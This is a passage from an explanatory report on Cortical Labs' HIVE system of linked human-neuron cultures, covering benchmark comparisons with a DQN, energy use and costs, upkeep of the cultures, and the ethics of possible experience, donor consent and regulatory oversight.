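It is not publicly known whether HIVE's DQN was the same program, and the matching 25% margins in the two projects are not enough to show that it was.

If the games and the scoring were the same, the DQN that practised for longer would fall between the two HIVE scores. At about 75%, it would be about five percentage points ahead of the units that decided together and five behind the specialist groups. Those gaps mean little without error margins. HIVE might still have reached its scores with much less practice, but Cortical Labs has not said how much its units had.

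If the tasks were different, the 75% can't be compared with HIVE's result. Even if both results are percentages of a maximum score, that maximum could be easier to approach on one grid than on another.

HIVE's single-unit comparison is also less informative than it appears, because the 40% is the best unit's score. Suppose all 15 units took the test and their true average was 32%, the same as the DQN's score. If their scores varied with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, the best of the 15 would be expected to score about 40% by chance. A typical unit might therefore be no better than the DQN. The average score of all the units would settle this, and Cortical Labs presumably has it.

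The larger gap is between a single DQN and a group of linked units, but programmers can group DQNs too. Seven copies of a DQN that start from different random numbers will make partly different mistakes, so a vote among them can correct some of those mistakes, as it can with cultures. Programmers could also give each DQN a different part of the task. The table shows which of these scores are public.

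| Arrangement | Cultures | DQNs |
|---|---|---|
| One learner | 40% (best unit) | 32% |
| Several learners choosing each move together | About 70% | Not reported |
| Specialist groups | About 80% | Not reported |

Until Cortical Labs fills in the last column, it is impossible to tell how much of HIVE's lead comes from using neurons and how much from using a group. If seven DQNs also rose from 32% to about 70%, the advantage would come from using a group. If they reached only about 40%, that would be good evidence that cultures gain more from working together than DQNs do.

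When units work as a group, their practice can also be counted in more than one way. If seven units steer one character for 150 steps, the seven cultures receive 1,050 rounds of feedback between them, and all 15 units would receive 2,250. For a single robot, it makes sense to count the 150 steps, because the robot moved only that many times. But if each unit practised in its own game before joining the group, all of that practice should count.

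In that case, a fair test would allow the DQN the same total number of steps. On the grid in the single-culture study, 1,050 steps are 35 games and 2,250 are 75. Both are more than the 20 or so games the best DQN needed to catch up with the cultures. Several DQNs could also pool their experience completely, because a program can train on steps that another copy recorded. Cultures have no comparable way to copy what another culture has learned.

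Zhou and colleagues describe the DQN as representative of modern reinforcement learning, but the method dates from the 2010s, and researchers have since developed programs that need much less practice. HIVE's results would be more convincing against one of those, or at least against a DQN that could reuse its past steps.

### Three lines that solve the task

A programmer who knows what the smell signal means can steer the character in the single-culture study with this rule, which involves no learning:

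1. If the smell is strongest straight ahead (0), move forward.
2. If it is strongest on the left (−1), turn left.
3. If it is strongest on the right or behind (+1), turn right.

If the character is facing up the grid and the food is two squares behind it, the signal is +1 and the character turns right. The food is now on its right, so the signal is +1 again and it turns right a second time. The food is then straight ahead, and the character reaches it in two forward moves. The signal is the same whether the food is to the right or behind, but turning right is a good move in both cases.

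The rule always makes the move that matches the signal, so it would score 100% from the first step on the study's measure of agreement between signal and move. The best cultures scored 53% in their fifth game.

Its game score could still fall short of the maximum. The signal gives a direction but not a distance, so the character may take a slightly longer route. For example, if the food is two squares ahead and two to the left, the shortest route takes five steps: two forward, one turn and two more forward. If the signal always points along the longer remaining distance, and straight ahead when the distances are equal, a character following the rule turns twice and takes six steps.

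Such detours, along with any random moves the DQN was still making, might partly explain why it levelled off at 75%. If the signal limits players to roughly that level, a true score of 80% on the same game would be surprising and would suggest that HIVE's game or input was different. Running the rule on both grids would take seconds and show how high a score the signal allows.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left such methods out. They acknowledge that the task does not need a powerful program, but argue that rule-based approaches, in which they include decision trees and lookup tables, cannot capture the complex way biological and artificial neural networks learn. They use the DQN to put the cultures' learning into perspective, not just to compare the highest scores.

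A DQN is worth including because, like a culture, it has to discover what to do from feedback, whereas the three-line rule contains knowledge that the programmer supplied. Neurons therefore shouldn't have to beat the rule to show that they learn. But the team also uses the DQN to gauge how difficult the task is, and the rule is more informative for that purpose. It shows that the task is trivial once one knows what the signal means, and that a DQN scoring 32% has barely begun to learn.

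The argument is weaker for lookup tables, because a table can learn. With three signals and three moves, it needs only nine numbers, one for the estimated value of each move after each signal. It can update them with the same formula as the DQN. In 150 steps, it could try each of the nine combinations about 17 times on average. Such a table might learn faster than a DQN with 43 adjustable numbers, and possibly faster than a culture. It would also be a more demanding test of the claim that neurons learn efficiently, since it isn't given the right moves in advance.

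### How does this compare with AI in late 2026?

Conventional systems already handle far harder control problems than a small grid. In Nield's article of October 2026, Kagan himself praises robots that walk, run and perform acrobatics, though he considers them weak at deciding when to do so. Those abilities don't show whether HIVE or conventional AI learns more from 150 steps.

WATTBA reports that the single-culture study's researchers limit their result to this one task and do not say that cultured neurons beat ordinary AI in general. Antipov adds that a higher score does not prove an advantage in speed or energy use.

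Guimaraes (2025) made a broader comparison by testing several kinds of learner on a maze, with human participants doing a virtual version of a task from an earlier mouse study. Humans and mice learned in very similar ways, and both outperformed a DQN and a language model. The result supports the idea that brains can learn quickly from little experience, although language models have improved a lot since. It also shows that a DQN is fairly easy to beat when practice is scarce. Humans and mice have whole brains, shaped by evolution and a lifetime of experience, so their success does not carry over to a flat layer of neurons that has never had a body.

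## What does HIVE cost in power, money and upkeep?

HIVE's 15 units draw about 375 watts, roughly as much as one powerful desktop computer, and would cost $525,000 at the reported list price. Cortical Labs has published neither figure for HIVE, so both are estimates from single units. A single culture probably uses several times as much electricity as a DQN to reach the same score on the grid task, so HIVE's low wattage does not show that neurons save energy.

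### The cells and the machine

Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder and chief executive, said that a CL1 uses less power than a handheld calculator, according to NDTV's *Startup Builds Data Centres Powered By Human Brain Cells, Not Chips*. Such a calculator needs far less than one watt, but the company's own measurements of the whole machine had a median of 22.7 watts. Zhou and colleagues collected 96,186 readings from 67 CL1s over two days of typical use, and 98% of the readings lay between 10.6 and 25.5 watts.

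Chong's claim could be true of the neurons alone. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 20 watts for a human brain. If a neuron on a chip uses as much power as one in a brain, the higher figure gives a culture of 200,000 neurons

20 W / 86 billion × 200,000 ≈ 0.00005 W

The whole machine draws almost 500,000 times as much power as its neurons. Nearly all of its electricity goes to the equipment around the cells, such as the pump, temperature control, electronics and on-board computer. More efficient equipment or more neurons in each machine could substantially reduce the power used per neuron, but more efficient neurons would save almost nothing.

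Stan gives the company's figure as about 25 watts per unit, while Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* gives 30. Fifteen units would draw 340 watts based on the measured median, or 375 to 450 watts based on the company figures. For a full rack, DataCentreNews UK reports 0.6 kilowatts for 20 units, and Stan reports 0.8 to 1 kilowatt, which would fit a rack of 30. None of these totals includes the incubators where new cultures mature or any separate server that coordinates the units.

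The life support also has to run constantly, even when nobody is using the neurons. At 375 watts, HIVE would use 9 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 3,300 a year. If electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $660 a year, which is tiny compared with the price of the machines.

### Why watts are not enough

Cortical Labs contrasts a CL1's 30 watts with up to 6,000 watts for a single GPU, according to Technology Decisions' *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne*. Zhou and colleagues use a milder comparison, with GPU workstations that draw 579 to 641 watts. Both comparisons show how fast the machines use electricity, but not how much work they do with it. For example, a 30-watt machine that took ten minutes to finish a job would use three times as much energy as a 6,000-watt machine that finished it in one second.

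Engineers often rate computers by how much arithmetic they do per watt. Zhou and colleagues argue that this measure doesn't suit neurons, because neurons don't do arithmetic and how they compute is still an open question. They expect fair energy benchmarks to be possible once researchers understand this better. Researchers can already make a simpler comparison by training a biological and a silicon learner on the same task until they reach the same score, then comparing how many joules each used.

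Most of the numbers for the grid task come from their study. With one of the preferred settings, a culture plays its five games in about 23 minutes, including rests. The best DQN needs about 20 games, or 600 steps, to match it. The study does not give the DQN's running time, so the table uses an assumed ten seconds, which is probably too long for such a small program. The laptop's power is also assumed.

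| Learner | Power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture in a CL1 | 22.7 W | 23 minutes | 31,300 J |
| DQN on a GPU workstation | 641 W | 10 seconds | 6,400 J |
| DQN on a laptop | 30 W | 10 seconds | 300 J |

The culture uses about five times as much energy as the workstation and 100 times as much as the laptop. The workstation would have to run for 49 seconds before it used more energy than the CL1.

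Even the cells alone use more energy than the DQN. At 0.00005 watts, they use about 0.06 joules in 23 minutes. The DQN needs perhaps 1,000 simple calculations per step, or 600,000 in total, and an ordinary processor uses roughly a billionth of a joule on each. That adds up to 0.0006 joules, a hundredth of what the cells use. The task is so easy that a program needs little computing to learn it, while the neurons have to stay alive and active however easy the task is. Brains look efficient because they do things that would take a conventional computer an enormous amount of calculation, and no culture has done that yet.

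A culture could save energy if each attempt used a lot of it. With a robot that draws 200 watts and takes five seconds per move, a culture would learn the task in about 36 minutes and a DQN in about 50. The robot and the CL1 would use about 480,000 joules, compared with 690,000 for the robot and a laptop running the DQN. This comparison would not hold if someone first trained the DQN in a simulation.

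Cortical Labs hasn't released the figures needed to do the same calculation for HIVE: the number of units in each group, how long they practised, and how much practice a DQN needs to reach 70% or 80% on the same grid. But linking units multiplies the energy used per answer. If a symbol takes two seconds, one 25-watt unit uses 50 joules on it and seven units use 350. In HIVE's symbol test, that extra energy would cut the errors from about 20 in 100 to one. This may be worthwhile if no single culture can reach 99% accuracy, but a conventional program might reach it with much less energy.

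### Buying or renting

HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* prices a CL1 at $35,000, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30. Fifteen separate units would cost $525,000, and a rack of 30 would cost $600,000. Tom's Hardware still put the price at about $35,000 in 2026. Cortical Labs makes the machines itself, so HIVE presumably cost the company less than a customer would pay.

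Remote access originally cost $300 a week per unit, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*, which would be $234,000 a year for 15 units. Robohorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026) gives a newer price of about $2,170 a month per "instance". If an instance is one CL1, the price has risen by two-thirds, and 15 units would cost about $390,000 a year. The newer price is less certain because it comes from a small website and the company's own cloud page lists no price.

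At $2,170 a month, renting a unit would cost more than buying one after about 16 months. But buyers also have to grow the cells and write the software, according to Spichak (2026) in *Biocomputing*. Customers who want to do neither can pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment. For renters, each job on the cloud service needs about a week of preparation, according to Particle.news' *Cortical Labs Pilots Wetware Data Centers and Opens Cloud Access*.

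FinalSpark, a rival, charges universities from $1,000 a month, plus a $1,000 set-up fee, for access to four organoids. Its customers share the organoids, so the lower price is not necessarily a better deal.

### Keeping 15 cultures alive

Neurons use up the oxygen and glucose in the liquid around them and release waste into it. Landymore reports in *Staff at New Data Center Powered by Human Brain Cells* that Chong told The Register staff remove the liquid every 24 hours. If HIVE's 15 units need the same care, staff would make 105 changes a week, which would take 17.5 hours at ten minutes each. The CL1's built-in pump could do this instead, though most cultures in the grid study did not rely on it.

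Upkeep starts well before a culture enters a CL1. Zhou and colleagues kept their maturing cultures at 37 °C in air with 5% carbon dioxide and replaced half the liquid three times a week, which comes to about 26 changes per culture over 60 days.

Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* gives a culture's lifespan as up to six months, but Chong told Information Age that the company had kept cells alive for 500 days "with no issues". Neither figure shows how long a culture keeps performing well at a task. Chong also said that staff have to replace the machine's tubing every five or six months, so the tubing may wear out before the cells do.

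If each culture works for six months, 15 units need 30 new cultures a year, or one every 12 days. Cultures take 60 days to mature, so about five would have to be maturing at any time. If the six months include those 60 days, each culture works for only four months, and the units need about 45 new cultures a year. With a working life of 500 days, they would need about 11.

Replacing a culture also erases what it has learned, because that learning is stored in the connections between its neurons, which nobody can read out and copy into new cells. Software stores the encoding settings, so they survive, but a replacement culture in one of HIVE's specialist groups would have to learn its part from the beginning.

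For now this loss is small, since cultures have not reliably kept a skill even from one session to the next. It would become serious if Cortical Labs made the learning last. Thomas Hartung, a biocomputing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Spichak that a biocomputing system that learns might need several years of training. A culture that lived for six months, or even 500 days, would die before finishing it.

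### The Melbourne and Singapore sites

Cortical Labs opened a site with 120 CL1s in Melbourne in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026). It had been assembling the racks since September 2025, and they now run its cloud service. At the measured median power per unit, 120 units would draw about 2.7 kilowatts. Stan notes that an ordinary server rack uses several kilowatts and a dense AI rack can use more than a hundred. There is no public information on whether HIVE's 15 units are part of the Melbourne site.

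The 20-unit rack in Singapore went live in August 2026 and has three partners. NUS Medicine, the medical school that hosts the rack, wants to speed up drug discovery and research into neurological disease. Rickie Patani, a neuroscientist there, supervises the growing of the cells. DayOne, which operates data centres, wants to find out whether computing capacity can grow with fewer resources. Cortical Labs is looking for commercial uses, and Chong named drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection.

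Singapore has tightened its efficiency rules while making at least 200 megawatts of new data-centre capacity available, according to a March 2026 statement by DayOne. The partners may later place up to 1,000 CL1 units in one of DayOne's commercial data centres, if the technology is shown to work and regulators approve. A thousand CL1s would draw about 25 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of the 200 megawatts. They would reduce electricity demand only if they did work that conventional servers would otherwise do.

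DayOne also wrote that the project would first measure the system's performance and efficiency. Stan points out that the August announcement contained no energy figures. A measurement of energy per completed task from that testing would be much more useful than another figure in watts.

### Nearer uses than general computing

Cortical Labs has promoted its machines as an alternative to AI that uses a lot of energy, but Chong told Information Age that biocomputing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon". Bloomberg judged the technology years or decades away from competing with conventional chips. The company has a more immediate case for drug testing and brain research. On its product page, it offers the CL1 as a replacement for some animal tests, saying that human neurons give more relevant results and let researchers see how a compound affects learning.

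Spichak reports that scientists already use such platforms to test how experimental drugs change the way neural tissue learns. For example, a researcher could record how well a set of cultures plays a game, give half of them the drug, and compare the two halves. The cultures would not need to beat a computer, because the researcher would be measuring the change in their behaviour. Human cells are the reason to use the platform for such tests, but in general computing they mostly add expense. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*, Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose theory inspired the feedback in the Pong experiment, said the technology's "real gift" is to scientists, who can use it to experiment on a small synthetic brain, rather than to computer science.

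Hartung considers remote access a good way for scientists to get to know the systems, but thinks that systematic experiments still have to take place in person.

For a drug test, 15 units are more useful than one, because cultures differ and a researcher needs several in each group. But the units should not be linked as HIVE's are. If treated and untreated cultures shared a game, the drug's effect on one culture would change the input to the others and spoil the comparison. Linking treated cultures only to one another would avoid this, but would leave the researcher with one linked group to measure instead of several independent cultures.

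## Could linked cultures of human neurons have experiences that matter morally?

Today's cultures very probably feel nothing, and joining them through software is unlikely to change that. Nobody can confirm this, because no accepted test exists for experience in a dish of neurons. The use of the word "sentience" since the Pong experiment has added to the confusion.

### Two meanings of "sentience"

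In their 2022 paper on neuron cultures playing Pong, Kagan and colleagues proposed that the cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In everyday English, "sentience" usually means the capacity to feel. A culture that gets better at Pong fits the paper's definition, but its play is not evidence that it feels anything.

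Scholars also use "sentient" in both ways. According to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, some writers call anything that responds to stimuli sentient, including plants, while others require good and bad experiences. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* reserves the word for experiences such as pain and pleasure, excluding bare sensation, which is neither good nor bad. If welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, a culture with nothing beyond bare sensation would have no welfare to protect.

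The 30 scientists who signed the critical letter in *Neuron* objected to the paper's main claim, that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". According to Balci and colleagues' declaration of interests, Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter and the other signatories commented on it. In their reply, Kagan and colleagues said they had meant the term to be "deflationary", like the technical uses of "surprise" and "belief" in the free energy principle. They suggested that papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard terms.

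*The disembodied brain cells playing video games* (Barnes, 2026), written after a visit to the company, quotes the paper's definition and concludes that the researchers had acknowledged making something that is "in some sense, aware". This misreads the definition, which requires only an adaptive response.

In *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) invited other researchers to settle the terms together, rather than defining them in the paper. They proposed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. If the experts still disagreed about a term, a weighted vote would decide. Kagan and colleagues also asked authors to mark whether a word, as they use it, refers to something measurable. "Learning" can refer to something measurable,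 but there is no robust measure of "phenomenal consciousness", or what it is like to have an experience.

### Why present cultures probably feel nothing

In The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation*, Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely said scientists think organoids are unlikely to feel pain because they are too small and simple. He put the largest at one or two million neurons, so a culture of 200,000 has at most a fifth as many.

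The arrangement of neurons probably matters more than their number. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) point out in *Playing Brains* that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a huge number of neurons but seems less important for consciousness than the circuits between the thalamus and the cortex. A flat culture has no such circuits, and Kagan and colleagues call its architecture "incredibly simple" compared with the three-dimensional brains of even small animals.

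Cultures also have no body. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* argues that organoids cannot be conscious without the combined sensory and motor experience that shapes a developing brain. This objection is slightly weaker for a culture in a closed loop, whose activity affects the signals it receives next. But the culture in the grid study received only three different signals and had three possible moves, far less than a body provides.

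*Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) compares organoids with brain tissue that surgeons have removed from people or animals. Such tissue can be much larger than an organoid, has a mature structure and may have formed memories, yet scientists generally treat it as non-conscious and without moral status. Anyone who worries about a culture should therefore worry at least as much about this tissue. But the usual view of removed tissue could be mistaken, so the comparison cannot prove that either feels nothing.

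Harris and colleagues describe a common view among neuroscientists that consciousness in organoids is "highly improbable" at present. They want ethicists to focus more on animals that clearly can suffer and on practical problems such as data privacy. One of them, Frederic Gilbert, had earlier written a commentary with Kagan against applying a precautionary principle to brain organoids.

### The case for caution

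Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think the sceptics are too confident. Heart organoids start to beat once they are mature enough, so the team asks why brain organoids should develop other brain functions as they mature but never consciousness. They also note that researchers doubted human brain development could happen outside an embryo until organoids showed that much of it could.

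Their argument is mainly about future organoids with several brain regions. They explicitly exclude organoids that model a single region, unless researchers join them to others. Even this case for caution therefore doesn't cover a flat layer of cortical neurons.

Milford and colleagues doubt that DishBrain was conscious but think a more complex successor could be. They compare DishBrain with a human embryo, to which Britain's Warnock Committee gave moral status from 14 days. They trace that decision to the embryo's human origin, its potential to feel pain and its potential to become an individual person, and say DishBrain arguably meets the first two conditions.

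*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* argues that human neurons alone do not confer moral status. Mouse cultures also improved at Pong, so if learning were a sign of experience, it would be one in mouse neurons too. The potential to feel pain would matter much more than human origin, but nobody has shown that these cultures have it.

Doctors have a measure, the perturbational complexity index, that might seem to help. They send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain, record the response and compress the recording like a computer file. A response that is both widespread and varied is hard to compress, so it scores high. The index can distinguish people who are awake from those who are asleep or under anaesthetic.

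Milford and colleagues expect that a culture has too few neurons to score highly. They add that nobody would know how to interpret its score anyway, since even infants score differently from adults. AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* reports researchers' concern that many supposed markers of consciousness may reflect information processing instead. If so, training could raise a culture's score without giving it any experience.

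### Does linking cultures change anything?

Theories of consciousness differ on what to look for in a linked system. No one appears to have published an analysis of HIVE under any of them, so the applications to HIVE here are inferences.

According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it generates information as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. This extra information is called Φ (phi). The table gives a simplified example with two on/off switches that update once a second. It shows how much their current state reveals about their state a second earlier, if all starting states are equally likely.

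| Rule | Both switches together | Each switch about its own past | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own state | 2 bits | 1 + 1 bits | 0 bits |
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 0 + 0 bits | 2 bits |

Separating the switches in the first row would lose nothing, so they are not a unified whole. In the second row, each switch's state depends entirely on the other, so separating them would lose everything. The theory's full calculation is more complicated, but it also measures what a system loses when it is divided.

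Seven cultures that vote on a symbol are like the first row because no culture's activity affects another's. The group's Φ is therefore zero, however accurate its votes are, so voting could make HIVE better at a task without creating a larger mind.

Cultures that steer one character together influence one another only slightly. Under the rules of the single-culture grid study, each culture receives one of three signals and one of two kinds of feedback about every six seconds. Each step can therefore carry at most log₂(3 × 2) ≈ 2.6 bits about what the other cultures did. Within a culture, thousands of neurons can affect one another every few milliseconds. The theory singles out the system with the highest Φ, which would therefore probably be a single culture, or part of one, rather than all 15 together.

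According to Wood and colleagues, some supporters of the theory set the threshold for minimal consciousness so low that very simple systems could pass it. On that view, each culture might already have a trace of experience. HIVE would then contain 15 separate subjects, the same number as if the cultures were not linked.

Global workspace theory instead ties consciousness to broadcasting. Many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and information becomes conscious when one process's result spreads widely enough for the others to use it. HIVE's specialist groups might resemble these processes, but if one group decides whether to go forward and passes a yes or no only to a second group, it isn't broadcasting its result.

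Joint steering is a closer match, because every culture may receive the new signal after each move. However, the game calculates that signal from the character's position, so the signal does not spread the content of any culture's activity. Software that sent one culture's activity to all the others would be a closer match still. But programmers could build the same arrangement from 15 small conventional programs, so anyone who thought the arrangement was enough for experience would have to accept that those programs have experiences too.

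Wood and colleagues take the case of assembloids more seriously. Researchers make these by fusing organoids of different brain regions, and nerve fibres grow between them. HIVE would be closer to an assembloid if it relayed spikes quickly and in both directions between many electrodes. The company could measure how close by stimulating one culture and recording the others, first with the link on and then with it off. A widespread, varied response that disappeared when the link was off would show that the units were acting as one network, but it wouldn't show that the network felt anything.

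### Could random stimulation be unpleasant?

In the experiments with Pong and the grid, cultures received random pulses after a mistake. Milford and colleagues argue that the free energy principle, which inspired this feedback, is also a reason to worry about it. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has proposed that organisms feel rising uncertainty as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. If that were true of the cultures, they would learn by avoiding something unpleasant.

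Milford and colleagues consider the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself that lets it experience states as its own, have preferences that events can frustrate, and be unable to distance itself from the resulting bad state. They find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffered, but they think the theory its creators used is compatible with all four conditions.

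The argument is weakest where it moves from surprise as a mathematical quantity to surprise as a feeling. Milford and colleagues acknowledge that not all predictive processes produce consciousness, even according to Solms and Friston. Solms also ties feeling to the conditions an organism has to keep stable, such as body temperature. The CL1 keeps a culture warm and fed however badly the culture plays, so missing the ball doesn't threaten anything the culture needs.

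Learning to avoid the pulses is weak evidence of experience too, because ordinary changes at synapses could produce that learning without any feeling. A DQN also learns to avoid penalties, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers.

In the Pong experiment, silence after a miss caused more disorder in a culture's activity than random pulses did, but it led to less learning. This fits poorly with the idea that disorder feels bad, because the worse experience would have produced less learning.

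Giving cultures a choice would provide better evidence. Researchers could test whether a culture gives up regular stimulation, which it otherwise seeks, to escape random pulses, and whether it still does so in a new game. Such trade-offs would suggest something more general than a reflex, although a program could also learn them. They would be more persuasive in tissue with brain-like circuits than in a flat layer of neurons.

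Laboratories could meanwhile look for the weakest and shortest feedback that still teaches a culture. This matters more for linked units because when seven cultures share feedback, a wrong group decision sends random pulses to all seven, including those that chose correctly.

### Whose cells are they?

Donors can have interests in how others use their cells even if the cells feel nothing. Kagan and colleagues report that the human stem cells in the Pong experiment came from two lines derived from the foreskin tissue of newborn boys. A newborn cannot consent, and an adult deciding on his behalf could hardly have foreseen the experiment.

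Barnes reports that Cortical Labs now grows neurons from the blood of "eager" donors, including the company's founder. He says some other companies buy material from donors who probably don't know how it is used. It is not publicly known whose cells HIVE contains. Because stem cells keep dividing, all 15 cultures could come from one person.

Informed consent for such a system would need to cover more than medical research. Donors might object to a company renting out their neurons, using them in a shooting game or connecting them to a robot. They would also need to know whether they could withdraw once the company had distributed their cells. Greely told The Scientist that better standards for donor consent are a priority now, whereas pain in organoids remains unlikely.

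### Who oversees the research?

Existing rules were written mostly for other kinds of research. The 2022 paper cites Australia's national codes for research on humans and animals, and an animal ethics committee approved the work with mice. Barnes reports that Cortical Labs has no ethics committee of its own but consults outside scientists and ethicists. The company does not have to follow their advice.

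The International Society for Stem Cell Research exempted brain organoids from some of its stricter review because it saw no biological evidence of consciousness or pain, according to Wood and colleagues. Insoo Hyun, who worked on the society's organoid guidelines, told Hamilton (2025) that the group had chosen to wait and see how the science developed. He said the time to recommend oversight had come "rather quickly".

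Two efforts to fill the gap produced reports in 2026. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* followed a meeting in California in November 2025. Its summary calls for clear direction on donor consent and on when research needs specialised review, and for five to ten years of funding. The Dana Foundation's *Toward global oversight of human neural organoid and assembloid research* adds that funders and journals can require proof of ethical review. Such a requirement would not have affected the HIVE announcement, which Cortical Labs made without a journal paper.

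In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) recommended that regulators, tissue banks, funders and journal editors write best-practice guidance together. Discussions had begun by July, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

Both reports focus on three-dimensional tissue, although the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' report also covers "similar models". HIVE's flat cultures could fall outside rules that depend on a tissue's shape, even though, unlike most organoids, they receive feedback and influence a game. Rules could instead require review when researchers train neurons with feedback or link several cultures, whatever their shape. Any limit on the number of neurons would have to specify whether it applied to each culture or to all 15 together.
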